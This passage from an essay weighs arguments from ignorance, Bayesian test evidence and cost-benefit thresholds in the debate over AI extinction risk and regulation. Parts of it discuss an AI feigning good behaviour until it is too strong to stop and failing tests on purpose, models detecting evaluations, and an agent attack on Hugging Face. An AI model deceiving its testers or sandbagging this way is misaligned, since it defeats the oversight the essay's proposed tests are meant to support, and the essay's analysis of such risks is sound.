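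Cowen's essay also contains a better argument, which Alexander does not take up. Cowen thinks most living Americans have known a long calm, with their country dominant and technology changing slowly, and that this calm is about to end whether or not they hold AI back. Given that, he would rather have an upheaval that brings immense benefits, helps with other dangers to humanity and keeps China from taking the lead. This compares the available choices, as a sound argument about policy should, but it depends on forecasts. Cowen also expects the technology to do considerably more good than harm, although he insists in the same essay that no one can foresee such things. If he can make that forecast, others can forecast harms. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Response to Tyler Cowen* adds that some harms are much easier to foresee than a technology's long-run effects. An engineer can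 predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society.

### Believing and acting

The charge of arguing from ignorance is decisive against concluding that a catastrophe is likely because no one can rule it out. The lack of a disproof doesn't establish any probability, let alone a high one.

A different conclusion is that nobody should proceed as if a catastrophe were impossible. That conclusion is about what to do, and it can be right even if a catastrophe is unlikely. Shooting instructors don't believe that most guns are loaded, but they teach people to treat every gun as loaded until they have checked it. The rule makes sense because an unchecked gun is loaded often enough to matter, a mistake can kill, and checking takes a few seconds. If checking took a year, or if only one gun in a trillion were loaded, they would need a different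 rule.

An argument for action on AI needs similar premises, including a reason to think that catastrophe is likely enough to make a measure worthwhile. Without them, the inability to rule out a catastrophe supports only the conclusion that a plan is unjustified if it would make sense only at a probability of exactly zero.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford make a related point about slippery-slope arguments, which oppose a measure because of what it might lead to. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006), they compare the objection that legalising cannabis would lead more people to take heroin with the objection that it would lead more people to listen to reggae. Even if both effects were equally likely, the first objection would be much stronger. But the objection that banning automatic weapons would be the first step towards a communist state is weak, because that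 outcome, even if it would be terrible, is too unlikely to follow.

Advocates sometimes blur the difference between a risk that exists and a risk large enough to act on. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) considers the hope that a superintelligent machine would discover objective moral truths and obey them. He is sceptical but cannot exclude it. He argues that this possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero, so AI still poses an existential risk. That is correct if any probability above zero counts as a risk, but many things that nobody worries about would then count as risks too. In a footnote, Häggström clarifies that by "nonzero" he does not mean "very small", and he puts the risk over the next hundred years at around 10 percent. That figure could justify expensive measures, but it rests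 on the case he makes in a separate book, not on being unable to rule catastrophe out.

Critics also blur belief and action. *Tyler Cowen*, on the Stanford blog The Book Haven, quotes Cowen as never having been convinced that AI will destroy the world. Someone who put the chance at 10 percent could truthfully say the same. In the episode description of Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also objects that worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is "far from certain". The loss of freedom is a real drawback and should be weighed against the risk. The lack of certainty matters much less, because people usually buy smoke alarms without being certain there will be a fire.

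### When absence of evidence is evidence

It can be reasonable to infer something from a lack of evidence. The philosopher Douglas Walton gives the example of a traveller who wants to know whether the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. The timetable does not list Hatfield, so the traveller concludes that the train does not stop there. The inference is good because a timetable is supposed to list every stop. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) reports that Walton found the same form of reasoning in chemistry, where a test for a substance comes out negative, and in history, where scholars draw conclusions from what their sources do not mention.

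Walton thought that many such inferences produce presumptions. Macagno (2010) explains in *Dialectical and Heuristic Arguments* that a presumption is a conclusion people may hold while their knowledge is incomplete but must be ready to withdraw. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird, for example, may presume that Tweety flies until they learn that Tweety is a penguin. *Presumptions, and How They Relate to Arguments from Ignorance* (2019) concludes, however, that presumptions and arguments from ignorance are connected at best in practical arguments, those about what to do. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, also criticises Walton's account but defends the argument from ignorance as a decent form of practical reasoning. The gun rule fits this view because it is about how to handle a gun, and people can follow it while believing that the gun is probably empty.

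Few sources are as complete as a timetable. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) give the example of an office picnic in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* Someone asks whether Smith is coming, and the organiser answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, the questioner learns almost nothing from this. If everybody has replied, Smith is coming. The more people have replied, the more confident the questioner should be that he is coming.

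Probability theory can express this in numbers. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the textbook examples of the fallacy are "not unsound but simply weak". It treats reasoning as revising credences in light of evidence. How much a negative result should change a credence depends on how likely the test was to come out positive if there was something to find. The argument for ghosts is weak because people have no good way of detecting ghosts and had little reason to believe in them to begin with.

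Suppose a tester has a credence of 10 percent that an AI system is dangerous, and the system passes a safety test. By Bayes' theorem, the new credence is

P(danger | pass) = P(pass | danger) P(danger) / [P(pass | danger) P(danger) + P(pass | safe) P(safe)].

Suppose that out of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. If the test wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe systems, 45 of them fail and 855 pass. If it catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones, 10 of those pass. So 10 of the 865 systems that pass are dangerous, or about 1.2 percent. The table repeats the calculation for worse tests.

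| Share of dangerous systems the test catches | Dangerous systems among those that pass | Credence in danger after a pass | Credence in danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 of 865 | 1.2% | 67% |
| 30% | 70 of 925 | 7.6% | 40% |
| 5% | 95 of 950 | 10% | 10% |

A test that flags 5 percent of dangerous systems and 5 percent of safe ones is useless, because its result does not depend on whether the system is dangerous. Yet when a system passed, the developer could truthfully announce that the test had found no evidence of danger. To judge whether such an announcement is reassuring, people need to know how often the test would have caught a dangerous system.

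They also need a starting credence. A person who began at 50 percent would still be at about 9.5 percent after the system passed the best of these tests, which is roughly where the first tester started. So two people can agree completely about the quality of a test and still disagree about whether the system is safe enough to release.

Experiments suggest that ordinary people weigh negative evidence in roughly the way the theory recommends. In 2004, Oaksford and Hahn found that participants thought an argument was stronger if it rested on fifty tests instead of one, and were more convinced by positive evidence than negative. A year later, Hahn and colleagues had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues about topics such as privatising public transport and rate from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27.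 The source made a far bigger difference. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those from an unreliable one, such as people interviewed in the street, averaged 3.21.

The textbook argument for ghosts goes further than a negative test because its conclusion is that something exists, based on the lack of proof that it doesn't. In another experiment, 72 students also judged arguments of this form, including one about whether a book was on the library shelf. They were more willing to conclude that the book was there because the catalogue didn't show it as missing (6.16) than that it was missing because the catalogue didn't show it as there (4.0). These ratings don't prove that the students were right, but they fit the idea that the strength of such an argument depends on how much we can learn from what a source leaves out.

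The first form of the fallacy can therefore be a good argument. "Nobody has shown that this model is safe" would be evidence of danger if competent people had tried hard to show it, using methods that usually work on safe models, and failed. Nobody yet has such methods for advanced AI, so a failure to show that a model is safe is only weak evidence that it is dangerous.

### Teapots and invented catastrophes

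In a 1952 essay, Bertrand Russell gave the best-known example of a claim that nobody can disprove. He imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars. Russell thought it would be nonsense to expect people to believe this just because nobody could refute it.

It is reasonable to disbelieve in the teapot because teapots come from potteries, and in 1952 no one had a rocket that could put one into orbit around the Sun. Telescopes can't help, because they would show nothing whether or not the teapot was there. Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* similarly allows that if someone claims without evidence that the president is a shape-shifting reptile from another dimension, it is reasonable to conclude that the president probably isn't one.

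The same test applies to catastrophes. Suppose someone claims that a hidden civilisation will destroy the Earth if humans build a superintelligent machine. Nobody can disprove this, or the rival claim that the civilisation will destroy the Earth if humans fail to build one by 2040. If being unable to rule out a catastrophe were enough to justify precautions, humanity would have to both stop AI research and speed it up. Advocates of action on AI need to show how the catastrophe they fear differs from these.

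Some of Bengio's opponents believe that humans are already at the peak of possible intelligence, so machines will never surpass them. He answers that this "cannot be disproved but is very unlikely". He is right that a belief needs more support than a lack of disproof, and the critics may hold his own claims to the same standard.

A mechanism is the most useful thing to add, because it turns a bare possibility into a series of steps that people can dispute one by one. Advocates most often cite the one in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that the first machine much more intelligent than people could gain a decisive advantage over them. In his view, nothing guarantees that it would be benevolent, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Whatever its goal, it would probably find it useful to stay switched on and acquire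 resources, including those people need to live. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon dispute the claim about goals, arguing that a machine able to outthink humans in every field would also reason better about ethics and would revise a goal that required killing everyone. Häggström replies that the machine would judge any new goal by the goal it already had. People can't argue about the hidden civilisation in this way, because nothing connects it to anything they know.

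Partial evidence of a danger is an observation that is more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 may be an example. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, argues that the attack shows negligence. He writes that millions of programmers use similar agents with few problems, but OpenAI removed restrictions, added dangerous features and released many agents into a poorly secured environment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that one will get through without crashing.

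If Newport is right, the attack is poor evidence that AI agents develop hostile goals of their own. It is still evidence for another step in the argument, that developers take risks to get ahead, because the people he accuses of negligence work for one of the leading developers. Most scenarios of lost control include such risk-taking. The attack is only weak evidence about extinction, since attacking a company is very different from attacking everyone.

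It also matters whether informed people believe in the danger, provided that they state their grounds. Nobody who knows about astronomy believes in the teapot, whereas many leading AI researchers take the danger from AI seriously. But informed people can be wrong together, as the educated judges at Salem were when they believed in witches on testimony that no one could check. AI researchers also have a mixed record as forecasters. Bengio admits that before ChatGPT most of them, including himself, did not expect a system with its abilities for decades. Underestimating the pace of progress is not reassuring, but it is a reason to give more weight to their arguments than to their probability estimates.

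### What could count as evidence of safety

Some critics say the fear of AI is unscientific, even when it comes with a proposed mechanism, because nothing could prove it wrong. In *AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen likens the idea of AI deciding to murder humanity to a film about killer robots, and demands a testable hypothesis from those who believe it.

Nobody can test human extinction directly. Physicists couldn't directly test the fire in the atmosphere or the black hole at CERN either, so they tested the steps that would lead there. Andreessen's demand is fair when applied to the steps in an AI scenario. Testers can investigate whether a model deceives them, resists shutdown or can copy itself to other computers. Advocates who will not say what results they expect deserve his criticism.

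John Danaher, a legal scholar at Galway, found a deeper problem in 2015. Bostrom's critics had proposed keeping an advanced AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many trials. Bostrom answered that a hostile AI would have a strong reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop, a possibility he called the treacherous turn. Such an AI might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become.

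Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this with a reply that sceptical theists make in the philosophy of religion. One argument against the existence of God is that some suffering seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer burned unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to judge, because God may have reasons beyond their understanding. If so, no amount of apparently pointless suffering counts against the existence of God. In the same way, if an AI's good behaviour may always be deception, no amount of it seems to count in the AI's favour.

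Danaher sees two opposite conclusions that could follow from Bostrom's idea and does not choose between them. One is that the idea is absurd. It implies that a self-driving car in 2015 might already have been hiding its true intelligence, and it resembles the philosophical doubt about whether the Sun will rise tomorrow just because it always has, which people rightly ignore in daily life. The other is that Bostrom is right but does not go far enough. If no test can expose a hostile AI, and if short-term benefits may be part of its plan, people should stop all AI research and hope it is not already too late.

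The suspicion is less absurd than general doubt about the future because it has a specific ground. We have no reason to think the Sun is misleading astronomers, but a system that must pass a test to be released may do better by passing than by being safe. In September 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while they lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers designed this deception, not the cars, but it shows that a long run of good test results can be very weak evidence of how a system behaves outside the test. Researchers uncovered the deception by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test.

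A person also can't consistently treat bad behaviour in a test as evidence of deception and good behaviour as no evidence at all. Their credence that a system is deceptive before the test has to equal the average of their credences after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each result is. If a fail would raise it, a pass must lower it, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose 10 percent of deceptive systems fail a test, but only one safe system in a thousand does. Someone who starts with a credence of 10 percent should go up to about 92 percent after a fail and down to about 9.1 percent after a pass. A critic will think this person is overreacting to bad news and ignoring good news, but they are responding correctly to the test.

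Several kinds of observation would lower a reasonable pessimist's credence by more than that. One is an absence of clumsy lies. An AI is unlikely to become a perfect deceiver all at once, and Bostrom allows that there may be a moment when a system has first thought of deceiving people but has not yet hidden the fact. Danaher notes that nobody had been watching for that moment. If developers looked for it in every generation of models, using methods good enough to catch an unskilled deceiver, and found nothing, this would be evidence that the models were not becoming deceptive. The evidence would be weaker if the moment passed as quickly as Bostrom fears.

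Researchers can also measure how good their tests are by training models to hide flaws and seeing how often a separate team finds them without being told what to look for. A pass from a team that finds nine flaws in ten should count for much more than a pass from a team that finds one in twenty. Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, so the true catch rate could be lower. A method of reading a model's aims from its internal workings would also help, if it had worked on planted flaws, because it would not depend on the model's behavior. But Bostrom warns that a clever enough system might disguise its internal workings too.

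Evidence about a model's abilities depends less on its honesty. If several successive generations of models were no more capable than the last despite much larger investment, the trend of rising abilities that Bengio points to would have ended. An advocate who did not then lower their credence would deserve the comparison with sceptical theism.

Testers also have advantages over theologians, who cannot create the world again with one detail changed to see what God does. A developer can run the same AI model thousands of times, alter its information about who is watching, and compare the results. These methods work best on systems less capable than the people testing them. They might all fail on a much more capable system, as Danaher's second argument assumes, and a pass would then be as uninformative as a pass on the worst test in the table. A credence of 10 percent would stay at 10 percent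 and would not rise just because the system might be deceiving everyone, so the possibility of perfect deception cannot by itself justify shutting down AI research. Whether a shutdown is justified would depend on how high the credence was before the test and on what would be lost in a shutdown.

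## The burden of proof and the cost of being wrong

Someone deciding whether to guard against a possible danger can err by taking precautions against a danger that isn't real (a false positive) or by ignoring one that is (a false negative). The worse a false negative would be compared with a false positive, the less evidence they need before they act. They can act without believing the danger is real, just as people treat every gun as loaded without believing that every gun is.

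The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence was strong enough. People should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

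The philosopher Heather Douglas, who has since developed the idea, contrasts hospitals with courts in a passage that Huw Price quotes in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one could kill them. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because punishing the innocent is worse. Douglas thinks scientists, like everyone else, should have to consider what their mistakes might do rather than leave the consequences to others.

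### Big bang, low bar

Price, a philosopher who used to direct research at a Cambridge centre on existential risk, wanted a slogan for this as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and chose "big bang, low bar". It means that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of cold fusion, applies the same principle to scientists who decide which ideas deserve a hearing.

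His main example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the eve of the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous to fly, and Thiokol at first recommended a delay. One NASA official said he was appalled, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

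An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people, so Price suggests a stricter standard, that of commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

It is crude partly because a one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 800 deaths. Kent, who wanted the risk from a collider to be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, would consider that chance much too high. The airline figure is also a risk per flight, and Price does not specify whether his limit applies to each AI system, each year or the whole technology. If it applies to each system, a thousand systems that just met it would together carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

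Price concludes that anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction from AI needs an exceptionally strong case. He thinks a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* lacked one when it dismissed such warnings as fearmongering, and he calls the dismissal "little short of reckless".

His rule is for deciding which dangers deserve attention, not what to do about them. NASA could have avoided the *Challenger* disaster by waiting for warmer weather, but waiting ten years for safer AI would be a far greater sacrifice and might not help.

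### The action threshold

A simple formula takes account of the cost of a measure and how well it works. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody takes the measure, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the measure, and r the share of the risk that the measure removes. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay C and still face an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The measure is worth taking if

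C + (1 − r)pL < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C / (rL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the measure is worth its cost.

Suppose that waiting for warmer weather would have cost NASA $1 million, that losing the shuttle and its crew would cost $3 billion, and that waiting would have removed a tenth of the total risk of the flight. The threshold for waiting is then a total risk of $1 million / (0.1 × $3 billion), or 1 in 300. NASA should have waited if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and launched if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right.

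To apply the formula to human extinction, we need a value for L. American regulators value a life at around $10 million. This doesn't mean that anyone would die for that sum. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Counting only the 330 million people in the United States, extinction would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion. A measure that costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth taking if

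p > $100 billion / (0.1 × $3.3 quadrillion) ≈ 0.03 percent,

or about 1 in 3,300. Many critics of the AI argument would put the risk higher than that. But the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The table varies the cost and the effect, with $3 trillion standing for roughly a tenth of a year's American GDP.

| Cost of the measure | Threshold if it removes 10% of the risk | If it removes 1% | If it removes 0.1% |
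|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| $100 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| $3 trillion | 0.9% | 9% | 91% |

An assessment of the measure has to count everything people lose because of it, such as earlier access to medicines. Leaving out foreigners and future generations raises the threshold.

The benefit of a measure depends on p and r only through their product, so overestimating r tenfold is as big a mistake as overestimating p tenfold. Debates about AI focus far more on p, although r is at least as hard to estimate. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes that some measure prevented. Some measures could increase the risk, in which case r is negative and no value of p would justify them.

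*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey that asked 272 experts to imagine that companies and governments had adopted cost-effective safeguards. The experts expected all 24 risks to become less severe, but for each of five risks they still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. These estimates are for a whole package of safeguards, so they don't give r for any single measure.

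Even the right value of p is unclear, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the formula, p is meant to be the probability of catastrophe without the measure. For an asteroid, this is the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies already work on making their systems controllable, because customers want products that do as they are told, so nobody knows what "no precautions" would look like. Probabilities can still be useful here, contrary to the reader's conclusion, because a government needs only to compare the future with a given measure to the future without it. However, forecasters usually don't say which safeguards their published estimates assume.

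### What such calculations recommend

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety. Some advocates of reducing extinction risk rely on the vast number of people who might live in the future, but Shulman and Thornley avoid this argument because it would demand sacrifices that no democracy would accept. They consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI together, and from published estimates they calculate a chance of about 1.85 percent that one of them will kill at least five billion people in the next decade.

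They list precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and claim that these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans already alive, so the precautions would be worth more than they cost even if future generations count for nothing.

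The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to picture a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They find it plausible that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. This makes the claim vivid but adds no evidence for it. On their figures, the spending would not be worthwhile if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points.

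Most of the money would fund work on pandemics, and only up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. The AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That reduction is also a guess, but a modest one, which suggests that research is much easier to justify than a pause.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone and recommends spending far more. He points out that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, someone should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. That amount is more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

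His main calculation assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction after about ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Since nobody knows the right assumptions, he also ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. The best level in his main calculation also drops to zero if the risk is 0.1 percent or if spending is five times less effective.

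His recommended amounts are hard to reconcile with his own figures. Ten years at 15.8 percent of GDP would cost each American about $134,000. In his model this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which at $10 million a life is worth only about $33,000. He appears to have weighed the value of the lives saved against one year's spending instead of ten. With the formula above, spending a year's GDP of about $28 trillion to remove a quarter of the risk is worthwhile only if

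p > $28 trillion / (0.25 × $3.3 quadrillion) ≈ 3.4 percent.

In his model, the first dollars do more good than later ones, but even they are justified only if the risk is at least about 2.5 percent. On his assumptions, the spending isn't justified at a risk of 1 percent but could be at 5 percent, the lower of the two median answers in the survey of AI researchers that he cites.

Jones also shows how much reasonable guesses about r can differ. The example with a threshold of 0.03 percent assumed that $100 billion would remove 10 percent of the risk. On Jones's assumptions, the same sum would remove about 0.12 percent, or roughly one-eightieth as much, and nobody has measured either figure.

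### Who owes whom a justification

Price puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict AI because of it. They argue that a government must be able to justify its use of power to the people it restricts, and that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They think every estimate of extinction risk from AI is such a belief, because no forecaster can base one on past cases or an accepted theory. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. People who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a danger they may reasonably doubt.

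This objection can stand even if a restriction passes the cost-benefit test. Likewise, a criminal court doesn't send people to prison on the grounds that the expected benefits outweigh the harms. Price uses the courtroom to show that when one mistake would be worse than the other, the burdens of proof are unequal too. But the comparison may suit Narayanan and Kapoor better, because in a criminal court the state must prove its case.

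Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He argues that the principle would invalidate a large share of existing laws, since reasonable people reject the grounds for many of them. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without being able to calculate the risks precisely. If an agency's own scientists reported that a new technology could do enormous harm but could not say how likely this was, few people would want the agency to do nothing. For such cases he recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He accepts that regulation could still be wrong if the benefits it prevented probably outweighed the harms.

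Tokson's examples show that governments act on risks they can't quantify, but they don't prove that governments are entitled to. Regulators also had more evidence in those cases, such as measured warming and past pandemics, and Tokson concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater. But he is right that the principle is too strong as it stands. The principle also overlooks the people whom AI might harm. A company building a system that could kill them exposes them to a risk that many of them reasonably reject. Laws against reckless driving restrict drivers who have not yet hurt anyone, to protect everyone else on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody seriously disputes the danger of reckless driving.

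Their argument applies more strongly to some measures than to others. They think a government owes people a better explanation when a policy burdens them heavily, and above all when it burdens some people much more than others. A research grant burdens people only through the taxes that pay for it. A rule that makes companies report serious incidents restricts them a little, but a government can defend it without mentioning extinction, because criminals already use AI for fraud and blackmail. A long pause or a ban on open models is much harder to defend on the grounds of fraud and blackmail. The government would have to rely mainly on the threat of catastrophe, and people who doubt that threat could fairly object.

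Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to adopt policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. A reader asked whether the policies should also be good if the risk is high, since a reporting rule might be worthwhile when the risk is low but inadequate when it is high. The same reader challenged their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can forecast that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident about how a restriction would change it. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue for the claim in a later essay.

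### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Around the same time, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

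Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demands for more evidence can delay action until it is too late. They print three such demands and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from the letter against the California bill, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The three sound alike, but by 1965 researchers had linked smoking to cancer in large studies of smokers, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophe. The history shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that every such demand is a misuse.

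Their better argument is that the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to publish about their own products. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, which can leave out disasters that haven't happened yet. *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster before its last launch. Much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, and Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen people behind *A Path* did not disclose their business ties. Undisclosed ties would be a reason to read the article carefully, but they wouldn't make its argument wrong.

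They distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that a poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is not a reason to postpone process rules, because these help people understand the risks. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the United States and Britain each had only one of these fully in place, a government institute to study AI. They point out that if a registration rule covers too many developers, some companies fill in forms unnecessarily.

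A reporting rule like this can be worthwhile even if it doesn't directly lower the risk, because it can improve a later decision. Suppose a measure costs $3 trillion and would remove a tenth of the risk, so its threshold is 0.9 percent. The government thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5 percent or 0.1 percent. Its overall credence in catastrophe is therefore 2.55 percent, so if it has to decide now, it should take the measure. But if the risk is really 0.1 percent, the measure would prevent an expected loss of only $0.33 trillion, and the government would waste almost $2.7 trillion. The chance of this is one in two, so learning the true risk before deciding would be worth up to $1.3 trillion. No reporting rule would reveal the exact risk, but one that cost a few billion dollars would need to provide only a small fraction of that value to be worthwhile. The rule would be worth nothing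 if no possible finding could change the government's decision.

The two sides agree more than they seem to about measures that impose little burden. By the summer of 2025, prominent supporters of evidence-based policy were asking governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms and protect independent researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers, also recommends reporting by leading developers to generate evidence. The action threshold rises with the burden a measure imposes, so it implies the high standard that Bommasani sets for highly committal policies.

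Expensive measures are still in dispute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no policy. Waiting makes sense only if better evidence will arrive in time, and the report gives reason to doubt that it will. It finds that models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

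Researchers disagree about how much preliminary evidence should count. *Position* (2026) calls for stronger evidence in studies that attribute humanlike misbehaviour to AI models. It also sets out the opposing view that demanding high standards may be unwise if missing a real danger would do vastly more harm than a false alarm. Both views can be right, because a scientist can refuse to conclude from one suggestive experiment that a model schemes against its developers while a regulator treats the same experiment as enough reason to order more tests.

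Some evidence is missing because companies do not want to create it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A government can change this incentive by requiring the documents, or by letting courts compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors. A rule that makes developers supply the records can be justified because nobody else can supply them as easily. It does not have to treat missing records as proof that a model is dangerous, which would be an argument from ignorance.

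## The precautionary principle

For decades, environmental regulators have had to decide how much evidence they need before acting, and they have often waited too long. By the time scientists had established that asbestos causes lung disease, many people had already breathed in the fibres. The precautionary principle grew out of such cases. People usually sum it up as "better safe than sorry", but lawyers and philosophers have developed many different versions of it, which is why the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural. The measures these versions support against AI range from expensive interventions to little more than a study.

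### Harm, evidence and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson found in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that versions of the principle share a structure. Each version has a damage condition, which sets how bad the possible harm must be, and a knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence there must be that an activity could cause it. If both conditions hold, the principle prescribes a remedy, which may be anything from more research to a ban.

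The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures that protect the environment. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version at the Wingspread conference. They wanted people to take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly passed in 1982, is stricter still. Under it, an activity should not go ahead if people don't fully understand its potential adverse effects.

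| Text | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Potential adverse effects | Nobody fully understands the effects | The activity should not proceed |
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | There is a threat, but no full scientific certainty | States may not cite uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Harm to health or the environment | There is a threat, but science has not fully established cause and effect | People should take precautions, and the activity's proponents bear the burden of proof |

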